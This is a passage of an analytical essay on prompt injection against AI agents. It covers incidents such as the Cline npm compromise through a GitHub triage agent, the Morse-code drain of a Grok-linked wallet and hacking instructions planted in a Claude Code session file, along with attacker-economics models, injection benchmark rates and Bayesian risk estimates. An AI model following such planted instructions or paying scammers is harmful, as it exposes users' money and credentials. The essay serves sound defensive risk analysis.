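Zscaler tested both sites on its own agent with 26 different models. Four models made the payment. Two others judged the fake DeBank genuine, but only when they did not have the real site for comparison. According to SC Media, the attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none matched the amount the page requested. The scam was therefore a serious attempt with no confirmed victims. However, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, says that the campaigns caused financial losses. Counts of real attacks drawn from such databases will include some that nobody has shown to have worked.

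Criminals are also selling tools for indirect prompt injection. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint saw people developing and advertising such tools on closed forums. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) gives prices from about $150 a month. The advertisements show that sellers expect demand, but they don't show that the tools work. Check Point reports that an earlier market for chatbots built for crime declined after buyers found them technically weak.

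### Confirmed losses

Cline makes an AI coding agent that programmers install from npm, a public library of software packages. On 17 February 2026, an attacker published an unauthorized version of the coding agent. Rizwan's *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, traces the attack to a prompt injection flaw in the company's system for sorting incoming bug reports on GitHub, which used an agent built on Claude.

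Willison (2026) explains how a bug report could let an attacker publish a software release. The sorting agent could run commands, so an outsider could write a report that made it run the outsider's code. That code could plant altered files in a cache, a store of files that Cline's systems kept for reuse. The process that built Cline's nightly releases used the same cache and had access to the credentials for publishing on npm, so the altered files could steal those credentials.

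An attacker obtained Cline's publishing credentials and controlled its npm package for about eight hours. StepSecurity links about 4,000 downloads to the incident. The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, without asking the user. Cline says that no malicious code was delivered, but StepSecurity points out that OpenClaw keeps running after the user removes Cline and could expose passwords and keys on the machines where companies build their software. The attacker could have used the same credentials to publish something much worse. The actual effect was so mild that it might have looked like a crude demonstration if a researcher had reported it.

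The security researcher Adnan Khan had reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January, less than seven weeks before the attack. The attacker apparently took the method from Khan's proof of concept, which was already public. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, the attacker found it before Khan had chosen to publicize it. Willison blames Cline for not dealing with Khan's report promptly.

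The clearest direct theft happened in May 2026. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, was linked to a crypto wallet through another agent, Bankrbot. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that someone sent an instruction in Morse code on X, and the agents transferred 3 billion DRB tokens out of the wallet. This entry is also machine-written, but Giskard (2026), a company that sells AI testing, gives a similar account and values the tokens at $150,000 to $174,000. The thief sold them immediately. About 80% of the money came back after other token holders identified the thief, so the lasting loss was probably $30,000 to $35,000.

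Encoding is a standard way to get text past a filter, and Unit 42's ad page had already used encoded instructions in December 2025. It is less clear whether anyone had published this particular route, from Morse code through Grok to Bankrbot. The thief may have needed only a general idea that was already known.

*Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* counts at least six incidents in 18 months in which attackers drained agents that hold crypto, and says that nobody keeps a public record of such incidents. The maintainers of a tool that checks prompts for weaknesses wrote the post, and they acknowledge their stake in the subject.

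Attackers have also hijacked coding agents through the files they trust. Check Point's researchers discovered that a settings file inside a project could make Claude Code run an attacker's command as soon as it opened the project. Months later, a worm, or self-spreading program, planted itself in Claude Code and other coding tools as it moved between machines. Check Point says worms increasingly target AI tools this way and steal access keys as they spread. The timing is consistent with attackers learning from published research, but it doesn't show that the worm's creators had read Check Point's.

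Jailbreaks, in which the attacker is the agent's own user, have also caused harm. In a breach of several Mexican government agencies, the attacker pasted hacking instructions into a file that Claude Code reads at the start of every session, and Claude Code followed them in every later session. Check Point reports that sellers on criminal forums now offer ready-made files for this crude method.

### What the searches could not see

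Both web searches began with familiar phrases, so they were best at finding the crudest injections. Suppose the web contains 1,000 crude injections and 1,000 carefully adapted ones, and a phrase search finds 80% of the crude ones and 5% of the adapted ones. Researchers would find 850 injections, 94% of them crude, and might conclude that attackers rarely adapt their injections.

Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of injections directly tell the model to abandon its task. But their search phrases included many variations on "ignore previous instructions", so they were bound to find many injections of this kind. A message such as Zscaler's, which tells a coding agent that it needs a license key to fix an error, doesn't have to contain any of the usual phrases. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed heavily disguised and non-English injections, and they describe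 their count as a lower bound.

The searches also covered only some of the places where an attacker can leave text. Common Crawl skips most social media and pages that require a login, and Google plans to study social media separately. In the running example, the researcher's hidden instruction would arrive by email, which nobody outside an email provider can search. The Grok theft began on X and the Cline attack with a bug report. In both cases the attacker chose one agent with valuable access and sent it a message, whereas the web searches were for traps set for any agent that reads the page.

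The archive that Khodayari and colleagues searched dates from October 2025, and the latest one Google searched dates from February 2026. The Grok theft, the two campaigns Zscaler reported and Proofpoint's findings all became public later. The searches are good evidence that published attacks had not spread widely across the public web by early 2026, but weak evidence about the rest of the year.

The record of confirmed losses is biased toward those that are easier to notice. Anyone can watch tokens move on a public blockchain, and StepSecurity's monitoring software flagged the altered Cline package 14 minutes after its release. But if an email assistant forwarded a passport number to a stranger, the user and the provider might never find out. Crypto thefts and poisoned software packages may therefore make up a larger share of known cases than of all cases.

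### Is a demonstration almost an attack?

AIVSS treats a published demonstration as almost the same as an attack, with a threat multiplier of 0.97. The Cline case supports this with respect to effort, since an attacker who wanted to hijack the agent found a demonstration and needed little time to use it. The Grok theft also seems to have required little technical skill.

There is much less evidence that demonstrations often lead to attacks. Google found no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published the year before. Khodayari and colleagues found that 13 of 15,387 injections were attempts to steal data. Even Unit 42, which argues that attackers are now actively using injection, describes a gap between the severe attacks in earlier research and the mostly low-impact cases that people had seen in practice. The searches may have missed some attacks, so the gap may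 be smaller than it looks, but that is no reason to assume it is close to zero.

For ordinary software, researchers found that attackers had exploited about 22% of the vulnerabilities with public exploit code. Nobody can calculate the equivalent for agents yet, because there is no full list of demonstrations and no reliable record of attacks. The 0.97 might be right for some agents and far too high for others.

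The confirmed cases suggest which agents those might be. Any stranger could send text to Cline's sorting agent, and a successful hijack led to the credentials for publishing the company's software. The Grok wallet was similarly easy to reach and held money. For agents like these, it makes sense to respond to a demonstration almost as urgently as to an attack. An assistant that can only summarize web pages gives an attacker much less, and most of the injections in the pages it reads will be jokes or advertising. The email assistant is closer to the Cline and Grok cases, since anyone can write to it and it can send private data out. A lack of reported thefts from such assistants would be only weak reassurance, because few people could notice a theft.

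## What makes it worth an attacker's while to improve a crude attack?

An attacker who wants money gains from improving a crude attack if the extra thefts bring in more than the improvement costs. AI is making skilled work cheaper, and some agents now control things worth stealing, so more improvements should be profitable. But some developers have made their models much harder to hijack, and an attack tuned to one model may fail on its replacement. Nobody has measured the balance directly, though research on ordinary cybercrime helps identify what it depends on.

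### Profit across many targets

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that financially motivated criminals targeting two billion internet users can't be assumed to use every weakness a defender leaves open. They have limited gains and real costs, and they have to make a profit on average, so they need either attacks that stay cheap as the number of targets grows or an efficient way to find worthwhile targets. Security engineers have traditionally assumed that attackers will use any open weakness, which Herley considers reasonable where the stakes are very high.

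*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) uses similar reasoning to explain why most internet users come to no harm each year, even though many have poor security. In one example, a bank customer uses their dog's name as a password. Someone who knows the name could get into the account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth, so an attack that works on one person can still be unprofitable when tried on many.

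The email in the running example does better on this test. The sender doesn't have to learn anything about each user, because the same hidden instruction can go to every mailbox. Most of the effort goes into finding an instruction that works, which the sender has to do only once.

### Why attackers keep old exploits

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, describe an attacker who avoids unnecessary work. A new exploit is expensive to develop, while an old one costs almost nothing to keep using. Income from the old exploit shrinks as people patch their computers, and the attacker switches once a new exploit would earn enough to justify its cost. If both exploits work on the same version of a program, the model gives the time before switching as:

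Wait = ln(C ÷ r) ÷ δ

C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue per compromised machine, and δ is how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. Because of the logarithm, cutting C from 10,000 times r to 100 times r only halves the wait. The wait disappears when C falls to r.

Allodi and colleagues tested the model on attacks that Symantec's security software recorded on more than a million computers over up to three years. Attackers mostly kept to one exploit for each version of a program. When a computer was attacked twice, about 800 days had to pass before the later attack was more likely to use a new vulnerability than the old one. About 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. An earlier paper, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), found that the rate of new exploits depended on how often the software was updated, not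 on how long people had known about the vulnerability.

The one clear exception involved two flaws in Internet Explorer 7. Attackers used both, although one exploit should have been enough. The public code for one was essentially the code for the other, rearranged and with different variable names, so the second exploit took almost no work to make. Rewording a prompt injection may be more like this exception than like ordinary exploit development.

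The data dates from 2013 or earlier, and the model's variables explain only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines attackers hit. Allodi and colleagues also acknowledge other possible explanations, such as a shortage of people able to write exploits. Attackers sometimes move quickly, as they did when they began targeting React2Shell within hours of its disclosure. The model would also predict that quick response, because the flaw opened up a large group of new targets and working code was easy to copy once it was public.

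### A break-even condition

For a single attack, a simpler condition is enough. Improving it pays when:

Targets × rise in success rate × value per success > cost of the improvement

Suppose an attacker can reach 10,000 mailboxes and earns $5 from each successful theft. An improvement that raises the success rate from 1% to 20% brings in another 10,000 × 0.19 × $5 = $9,500, so it is worth buying at $500 but not at $20,000. The table varies these assumed figures.

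| Case | Targets | Success rate | Value per success | Extra income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10,000 | 1% to 20% | $5 | $9,500 |
| Only 1 mailbox in 20 holds anything saleable | 500 | 1% to 20% | $5 | $475 |
| Attack that already works well | 10,000 | 90% to 95% | $5 | $2,500 |
| Model that is hard to hijack | 10,000 | 0.2% to 2% | $5 | $900 |
| One agent with access to $150,000 | 1 | 1% to 20% | $150,000 | $28,500 |

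The value here is what the attacker gains, which may be much less than the victim loses and need not be money. Allodi and colleagues allow for attackers who gain reputation on hacker forums, and whoever took over Cline's software package used it only to install a legitimate program.

An attacker might also find it cheaper to send more crude emails than to write a better one. In the starting example, the crude email produces 100 thefts, and the improved one would produce 2,000. Sending the crude version to another 190,000 mailboxes would also bring the total to 2,000, and at a tenth of a cent per email, that would cost $190. This stops working if there aren't enough suitable mailboxes or if the larger mailing alerts the provider. An attacker who could earn more from stolen passwords might not bother with either approach.

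Attempts to improve an attack can also fail. If a month of work has only a one in four chance of reaching 20%, its expected return falls from $9,500 to about $2,400. An attacker considering that work would want to know how often similar attempts succeed. Published research can help attackers by reporting this, even when it contains no usable attack.

### What AI does to the cost

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, without human help. AISI had planted a weak route in earlier tests of this kind, but Zero Energy had no planted route and stronger security.

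GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives its median cost as $168 and median time as 15.4 hours. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of $429 and 42.6 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. So expert work that one model could not do in the summer cost a few hundred dollars by the end of the year, and the median cost fell by about 60% between the two successful models.

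A real attacker would face obstacles that the test lacked. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, although they had no passwords. AISI, however, regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do.

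Breaking into a network is also a different task from improving a prompt injection. But the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, and an attacker who adapts an injection goes through a similar cycle of trial and error. The cost of adapting one ranges from less than $10 against an undefended Gemini 2.0 to more than Yin and colleagues could afford against GPT-5.6 Sol.

AI has also become good at turning known software flaws into working exploits. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of this skill. The model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. On this test, GPT-6 Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less text. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in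 an attack. These results are for a version with fewer restrictions than OpenAI's default.

An outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports similar results. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Turning a crash into a takeover used to require a specialist, and a model can now do much of that work. A demonstration that only crashes the ordinary code around an agent is therefore less reassuring than it used to be.

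Criminals may not have access to the best models in the form the evaluators used, but they could try to jailbreak one or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. AISI compared open-weight models with the leading ones on cyberattack tasks and found that the gap had narrowed since 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months. According to The Decoder, the open models trailed by about seven months on one simulated network and cost a fraction as much to run. AISI cautions that its findings don't predict whether open models will match the latest jump in ability. If the lag stayed near seven months, then by the middle of 2027 a model without safeguards could do what GPT-6.2 Astra did.

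### Agents that are worth more to attack

In the condition, multiplying the value of a success by a hundred has the same effect as multiplying the number of targets by a hundred. If an agent can make payments, a few successes might cover the cost of an improved attack. An attacker could justify spending thousands of dollars to target a single agent with access to $150,000, about the value of the tokens stolen through Grok, as the last row of the table shows.

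Allodi and colleagues studied mass attackers, who hit large numbers of low-value targets with exploits from a shared pool. They excluded the specialized groups that study a few valuable targets and build attacks for them. An agent that holds publishing credentials or a company's money could attract these specialized groups, so a low average rate of attacks on assistants would be a poor measure of its risk.

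Higher value also makes it worthwhile to look for the right target. If only 10 of 10,000 agents can send money, an attacker who emails all of them wastes nearly every attempt. But public profiles, job advertisements or company marketing may reveal which agents can send money, and the attacker could then concentrate on those.

### Models that are harder to hijack

Developers can limit how much an attack's success rate can rise. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results on a benchmark of indirect injections, and other reports give results for earlier Claude models. The number of attempts matters as much as the model, so the table includes both.

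| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks chosen by Gray Swan, a security company | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a computer's graphical interface | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
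| GPT-5.5 | Same benchmark | 15 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |

Only the last four rows are directly comparable. On that benchmark, Anthropic cut the rate at which attacks succeed within 15 attempts by almost two thirds in one generation, while OpenAI's rate barely changed. If the benchmark rates held for 10,000 real mailboxes and each theft earned $5, an attacker would make about $1,000 from attacking assistants built on Opus 5 and $10,000 from attacking those built on GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker with a choice would target the weaker product, so one developer's progress may protect its own users without reducing the total number of attacks.

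The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the figures for Opus 4.5 and puts rates for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 as high as 92%. The rate for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts was 63%, well below the 99% expected if the attempts were independent, so here too the failures were probably concentrated in some cases.

Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time on a graphical interface. For the newer Opus 4.8, VentureBeat gives a single-attempt rate of 7.03% in coding, or 2.09% with extra safeguards. The newer model may be worse at resisting attacks while coding, or the attacker may have been stronger, and we can't tell which because the two models' coding rates come from different tests.

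Developers can sometimes prevent more attacks by improving the safeguards around a model than by upgrading the model. In Anthropic's browser tests, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Its attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time against both Sonnet 4 and its successor, Sonnet 4.5. Better safeguards reduced both rates to about 2% and cut the rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that by mid-2026, attackers had no successes against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports similar or better resistance than Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is strong evidence that Opus 5 resists the attacks in that test. But a test of 129 different scenarios would still have about a 27% chance of missing a new attack that works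 in 1 scenario out of 100.

### How long an improved attack lasts

Improving an attack is worthwhile only if the improvement keeps working long enough to justify the effort. The attacks that Google had tuned to Gemini 2.0 were about four fifths less effective against Gemini 2.5, so an attacker who had developed them would have lost most of the benefit when the model changed.

A program that writes attacks can stay useful longer than any single attack text. The one that Yin and colleagues trained was still almost a third as successful against the newer GPT-6 Luna as against GPT-5.6 Luna. That would give its owner a good starting point for more training, which someone starting over with a crude email would not have.

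Attacks transfer unevenly between developers' models. In the public hijacking competition, some strategies worked across several model families, while some attacks on Qwen worked on no closed model. Dziemian and colleagues warn that the competition may exaggerate transfer, because entrants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. Real attackers can also save effort this way, so this is only partly a flaw in the measurement.

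The competition also allows a rough estimate of what handwritten attacks cost. Entrants produced 8,648 successful attacks for a $40,000 prize pool, or about $4.60 per success. That understates the full cost, since many people probably took part for practice or reputation, and the organizers provided the targets. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout, so entrants didn't run out of working attacks, but their overall success rate didn't rise with experience either.

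An attack on Google's Workspace assistants can stop working without a new model. Gavish explains that the company collects attacks from its own testers, automated programs, paid outside researchers and public reports. Staff reproduce each one and add it to a catalog. A program generates variations of the attacks, which Google uses to retrain its detectors and to make Gemini better at ignoring planted instructions. In urgent cases, staff can change a setting to block particular text or links without waiting for retraining.

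Quick fixes work best on attacks that Google has seen. A published demonstration may therefore soon stop working against Workspace, while an attacker who uses a private variation on a few people could keep it working longer. Google doesn't say how long a typical fix takes or how many attacks survive the variations, so outsiders can't estimate an attack's lifetime from its account.

The work-averse model assumes that an exploit costs almost nothing to maintain, and Allodi and colleagues say that attackers might behave differently if maintenance became expensive. It would be expensive for an injection that needs tuning after every model update. Allodi and colleagues' earlier finding about software updates also suggests that attackers produce new exploits when updates close off their old targets. Better defenses could therefore lead some attackers to improve their injections and others to give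 up on injection.

### Cost against time

We can compare the two sides by calculating how long an improved attack must keep working before it pays for itself. If the attacker from the starting example reaches 1,000 new mailboxes a day, the improvement brings in an extra $950 a day.

| Cost of the improvement | Time needed to recover it |
|---|---|
| $10 | 15 minutes |
| $200 | 5 hours |
| $5,000 | 5 days |
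| $20,000 | 3 weeks |

If the provider blocks each new version after two days, a criminal who pays a specialist $5,000 to rework the attack loses money every time. One who can have an AI system do it for $200 makes about $1,700 from each version and can keep going. Cheap adaptation therefore weakens the protection that frequent patching gives, but this depends on the model being attacked. Against a model on which even a strong attacker reaches only 2%, the extra income in the table's earlier example would be $90 a day, or $180 over two days, so even the $200 version would lose money.

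A mass attack on a well-defended assistant that holds little of value therefore looks unattractive, even with AI to help. Attackers have much more reason to improve an attack when the agent can send money or publish software, because one success may cover the cost of many failures, and the attack may need to work only once before a fix arrives. The email assistant falls between these cases. An attacker can reach many people cheaply, but stolen passport numbers may not sell for much, and the income depends on how quickly the provider notices that mail is going to a stranger.

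## How far should a crude demonstration move a risk estimate?

How far a crude demonstration should move a risk estimate depends mostly on what people knew before they saw it. A security team that had never heard of prompt injection should become far more worried when a researcher's email hijacks its assistant 3 times in 100. A team that already expected such attacks to work should barely change its view of whether criminals will try one, and might even lower its estimate of the damage. Both teams also need to know how much harm a successful attack would do and how well the email might work after more effort, but they can learn little about either from the 3% success rate.

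### What 3 successes in 100 runs can show

Another 100 runs of the same email might produce one success or six by chance. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives the formula for an exact version, the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its lower end is the rate at which 3 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 3 successes in 100, the interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. The email might therefore cause anywhere from about 60 to 850 thefts if sent to 10,000 similar mailboxes.

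The usual textbook interval, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, would run from −0.3% to 6.3%. A negative success rate is impossible, and the upper end is too low. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this method is erratic for very high or low rates, particularly in small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results in small AI evaluations. The Wilson interval here is 1.0% to 8.5%, so choosing between it and the exact method hardly matters.

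If the email had failed all 100 times, its true success rate could still be about 3%, because an email with that rate fails 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 failures in a row. One researcher could report three thefts and another none, even if their emails were equally dangerous.

These intervals allow only for chance. They don't cover the possibility that the researcher's invented histories differ from real mailboxes, or that a more effective email exists.

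### Many attempts on one mailbox

If an attacker can keep emailing the same user and each attempt has an independent 3% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. But if the email always works on 3% of users and never on the rest, sending it to the same user again gains the attacker nothing.

Real agents probably fall between these extremes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the middle case for jailbreaks by letting the success probability vary from one request to the next, following a curve called a beta distribution. For the email assistant, one such curve gives this chance that n attempts on a mailbox all fail:

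(4.85 ÷ 5) × (5.85 ÷ 6) × … × ((3.85 + n) ÷ (4 + n))

The first factor is 97%, and each later one is closer to 100%, because a mailbox where several attempts have already failed is probably one of the harder ones to attack. After 15 failures, the chance that the next attempt works has fallen from 3% to 0.75%. The table compares the three assumptions.

| Assumption | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
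|---|---|---|---|
| Every mailbox has the same 3% chance | 3% | 37% | 95% |
| The chance varies between mailboxes | 3% | 20% | 38% |
| The email always works on 3% and never on the rest | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The numbers in the middle row are meant to resemble a real model's results. Schneier on Security quotes results in which a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 38%.

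All three assumptions predict the same number of thefts if an attacker emails many users once each, but their predictions differ greatly if the attacker targets one particular user.

The researcher could test which assumption is closest by sending the email another ten times to each of the three histories where it worked. If every history has the same 3% chance, she should expect about one success in those 30 runs. Under the middle assumption she should expect about six, and if the email always works on certain histories, all 30 should succeed. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a related measure for jailbreaks, which counts an attack as successful only if it works on all of several attempts. A data thief needs only one success, so that measure would understate the risk to a user, but it helps distinguish reliable attacks from lucky ones.

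### The chance that someone attacks

A success rate describes what happens once an attacker has sent the email. Whether anyone will send it is a separate matter, and Bayes' rule shows how a demonstration should change the answer. In its odds form, the rule is:

Odds after the demonstration = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing such a demonstration if attackers are going to exploit the weakness, divided by the chance of seeing it if they aren't. In Jacobs and colleagues' data on ordinary software, about half of the exploited vulnerabilities had public exploit code, compared with about 11% of the others, which gives a ratio of roughly 4.7. Nobody has the data to calculate one for AI agents, so all the figures in the next table are assumptions.

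| | Team new to prompt injection | Team that knows the problem well |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exploitation within a year, before the demonstration | 5% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio | 5 | 1.1 |
| Chance after the demonstration | 21% | 22% |

For the first team, a 5% chance means odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying by 5 gives 25 to 95, or 21%. The second team knows that entrants in a public competition hijacked all 13 models they attacked, so it expects a researcher to succeed whether or not criminals exploit the weakness. It might put the chance of seeing a demonstration at 99% if criminals will exploit it and 90% if they won't, which gives a ratio of 1.1.

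Both teams reach nearly the same estimate because the second had already counted the general weakness in its starting figure. If it used the first team's ratio of 5, it would count that weakness twice and arrive at 56%. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly argues that jailbreaks should be expected and judged by how much risk each one creates.

A team that expected a demonstration can still learn from its details, which may lower its risk estimate. Suppose skilled testers spend weeks attacking the assistant and fail. If the chance of that failure is 20% when real attackers will succeed and 50% when they won't, the likelihood ratio is 0.4, and the second team's estimate should fall from 20% to 9%.

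Publishing a demonstration can also cause attacks by giving people something to copy. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studied this among players who attacked one another with prompt injections. Players took 10.0% of the successful attacks they received and used them on someone else within a week. They did the same with only 1.0% of the near misses and 0.72% of the failures, even though the replies to near misses usually read as though the attack had worked. Criminals may behave differently from players in a game. Still, someone who copies the researcher's email and tries it twice has about a 94% chance of failing both times, so low reliability might discourage casual imitators.

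### Three ratings instead of one

A security team can rate three things separately: how much harm the attack would do if it succeeded, how easy it is today, and how easy it would probably become if someone worked on it. The table shows what evidence should change each rating.

| Rating | Evidence that should raise it | Evidence that should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if it works | The agent can send out private data, spend money or publish software, and nobody can easily undo the result | The agent has read-only access, or a person must approve the action |
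| Ease today | The attack works in the live product, often on the first try, and anyone can send it | It needs many retries, special access or an older model |
| Ease after effort | An attack that someone tuned on some cases also works on new ones, or similar agents have given way | Strong adaptive attacks fail, or the agent's design blocks the action |

Anthropic's draft jailbreak scale, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also scores harm and ease of weaponization separately. A jailbreak scores high on ease if it works on the first or second try, and low if it takes skilled prompting and many retries.

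*BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows why a single rating for ease isn't enough. It tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, starting with a fixed injection for each task and then revising it for up to 64 attempts. The table gives the success rates for four of the agents. The last column covers only attacks that had to change something in an application, not just alter the agent's answer.

| Agent's model | Original attack | After adaptation | After adaptation, changing an application |
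|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

Judged only on the original attacks, Sonnet 5 would look the weakest of these four, but it was the strongest after adaptation. Extra attempts explain part of the increase. If tries were independent, repeating the original attack 64 times would succeed about 27% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 32% on Kimi K2, so the revisions must have helped a lot on those two. The same calculation gives 73% for Sonnet 5, well above the actual result, which suggests that attacks on many of its tasks failed however often the attacker tried.

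A 3% result for the email assistant could thus fit very different ratings once an attacker puts in more effort. Choosing between them requires adapting the attack and testing it again. CAISI did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the UK's AI Security Institute. The testers developed new attacks on a random subset of tasks in a simulated office and measured them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one, and the new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings. The researcher could likewise refine her email on 50 invented histories and test it on another 50.

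The amount of work matters too. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a challenge in which teams attacked an email assistant, teams that got past a text classifier made 89 submissions on average before their first success. Against a defense that used a language model as a judge, the average was 506. A few teams needed far more, and the averages leave out teams that never succeeded. Typing hundreds of submissions would be tedious for a person, but a program could send them easily, so neither figure by itself justifies a low rating for ease after effort.

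### From ratings to an estimate

To turn the two ratings for ease into one expected success rate, a team also needs w, the chance that an attacker improves the email before using it:

Expected success rate = (1 − w) × rate today + w × rate after effort

The value of w depends on whether the extra thefts would be worth the work. Suppose w is 20% and more work could raise the success rate from 3% to 50%, close to the 53.6% that Google's researchers reached with email conversations on Gemini 2.5. The expected success rate is then 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 50%, or 12.4%.

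Most of that estimate comes from the second term, which the demonstration didn't measure. Moving the 3% to either end of its confidence interval changes the result only to 10.5% or 16.8%, while changing w to 5% or 50% changes it to 5.4% or 26.5%. After the first 100 runs, the researcher would probably learn more by trying to improve the email than by testing the same one another thousand times.

The two teams can now estimate how many thefts to expect in a year if a single attack would reach 10,000 mailboxes. Suppose the team new to prompt injection had assumed that 1% of malicious emails would work. It would have expected 5% × 1% × 10,000, or 5 thefts. With the new figures, it expects 21% × 12.4% × 10,000, or about 260.

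The experienced team had guessed that a crude email would work 10% of the time, so its expected success rate was 18% and its estimate was 360 thefts. The demonstration reduced that estimate by a quarter, to about 270. The same email multiplied the other team's estimate by about 50, and both changes are reasonable given what each team believed beforehand. These figures are invented, so a real team should repeat the calculation with its own and check which ones would change its decision.

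### What each kind of crudeness should change

The six kinds of crudeness affect different ratings.

| Kind of crudeness | Ease today | Ease after effort | Harm if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple payload | Raise, since more people could do it | Raise, since there is probably room to improve | No change |
| Low success rate | Lower | Little change | No change |
| Weak or outdated target | Lower, until someone tests the current model | Lower a little | No change |
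| Staged environment | Lower, until someone tests the product | Lower only if the missing part is a firm barrier | Use the real product's permissions |
| Harmless effect | Check that the harmful action works as often | Check this again after adaptation | No change |
| Unrealistic access | Lower | Lower only if attackers can't get or replace the access | No change |

The way a demonstration is staged can greatly affect how easy the attack looks today. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) used 20 scenarios to test whether it matters when an agent reads the planted text. The odds of success fell roughly threefold for each turn of delay, equivalent to a drop from a 59% chance on the first turn to 14% on the third. Part of the drop seems to come from agents that finished the task without reaching the text. In the researcher's test, the malicious email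 is the latest one and the assistant opens it immediately. If real users usually ask about several messages, her 3% could be too high for them.

The safeguards that a staged test omits may protect less than a vendor hopes. VentureBeat reports that in tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, added safeguards lowered the attacker's success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. A team that has only seen a test without safeguards should lower its rating of how easy the attack is today, but shouldn't assume the safeguards would have stopped it.

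A demonstration with a harmless effect does not show whether the agent would take a more harmful action as readily. In the study of delayed injections, models seemed more likely to resist deleting files than sending data to an attacker. The *BrowseSafe++* results for Sonnet 5 suggest the same, since the adapted attacks succeeded 40.57% of the time when they only had to alter an answer. A team that has seen only a harmless effect should test the harmful one before settling the ratings for ease.

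### Reports that make a flaw look worse

Someone who reads only a report of the test may react to how the report is written. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) studied this in *Narratives Mislead* with language models, which companies increasingly consider using to rate incoming reports. They gave eight models 240 bug reports from Huntr, a platform that pays researchers for finding flaws, and compared the models' CVSS scores with the scores vendors and researchers had agreed on.

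With the best instructions, the models chose the right severity band for 49.58% of reports. Always answering "Medium" would have been right for 39.17%. Wrong ratings tended to be too high. Every combination of model and instructions overrated at least 45% of the reports, and one overrated 91%. When the instructions included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low-severity reports.

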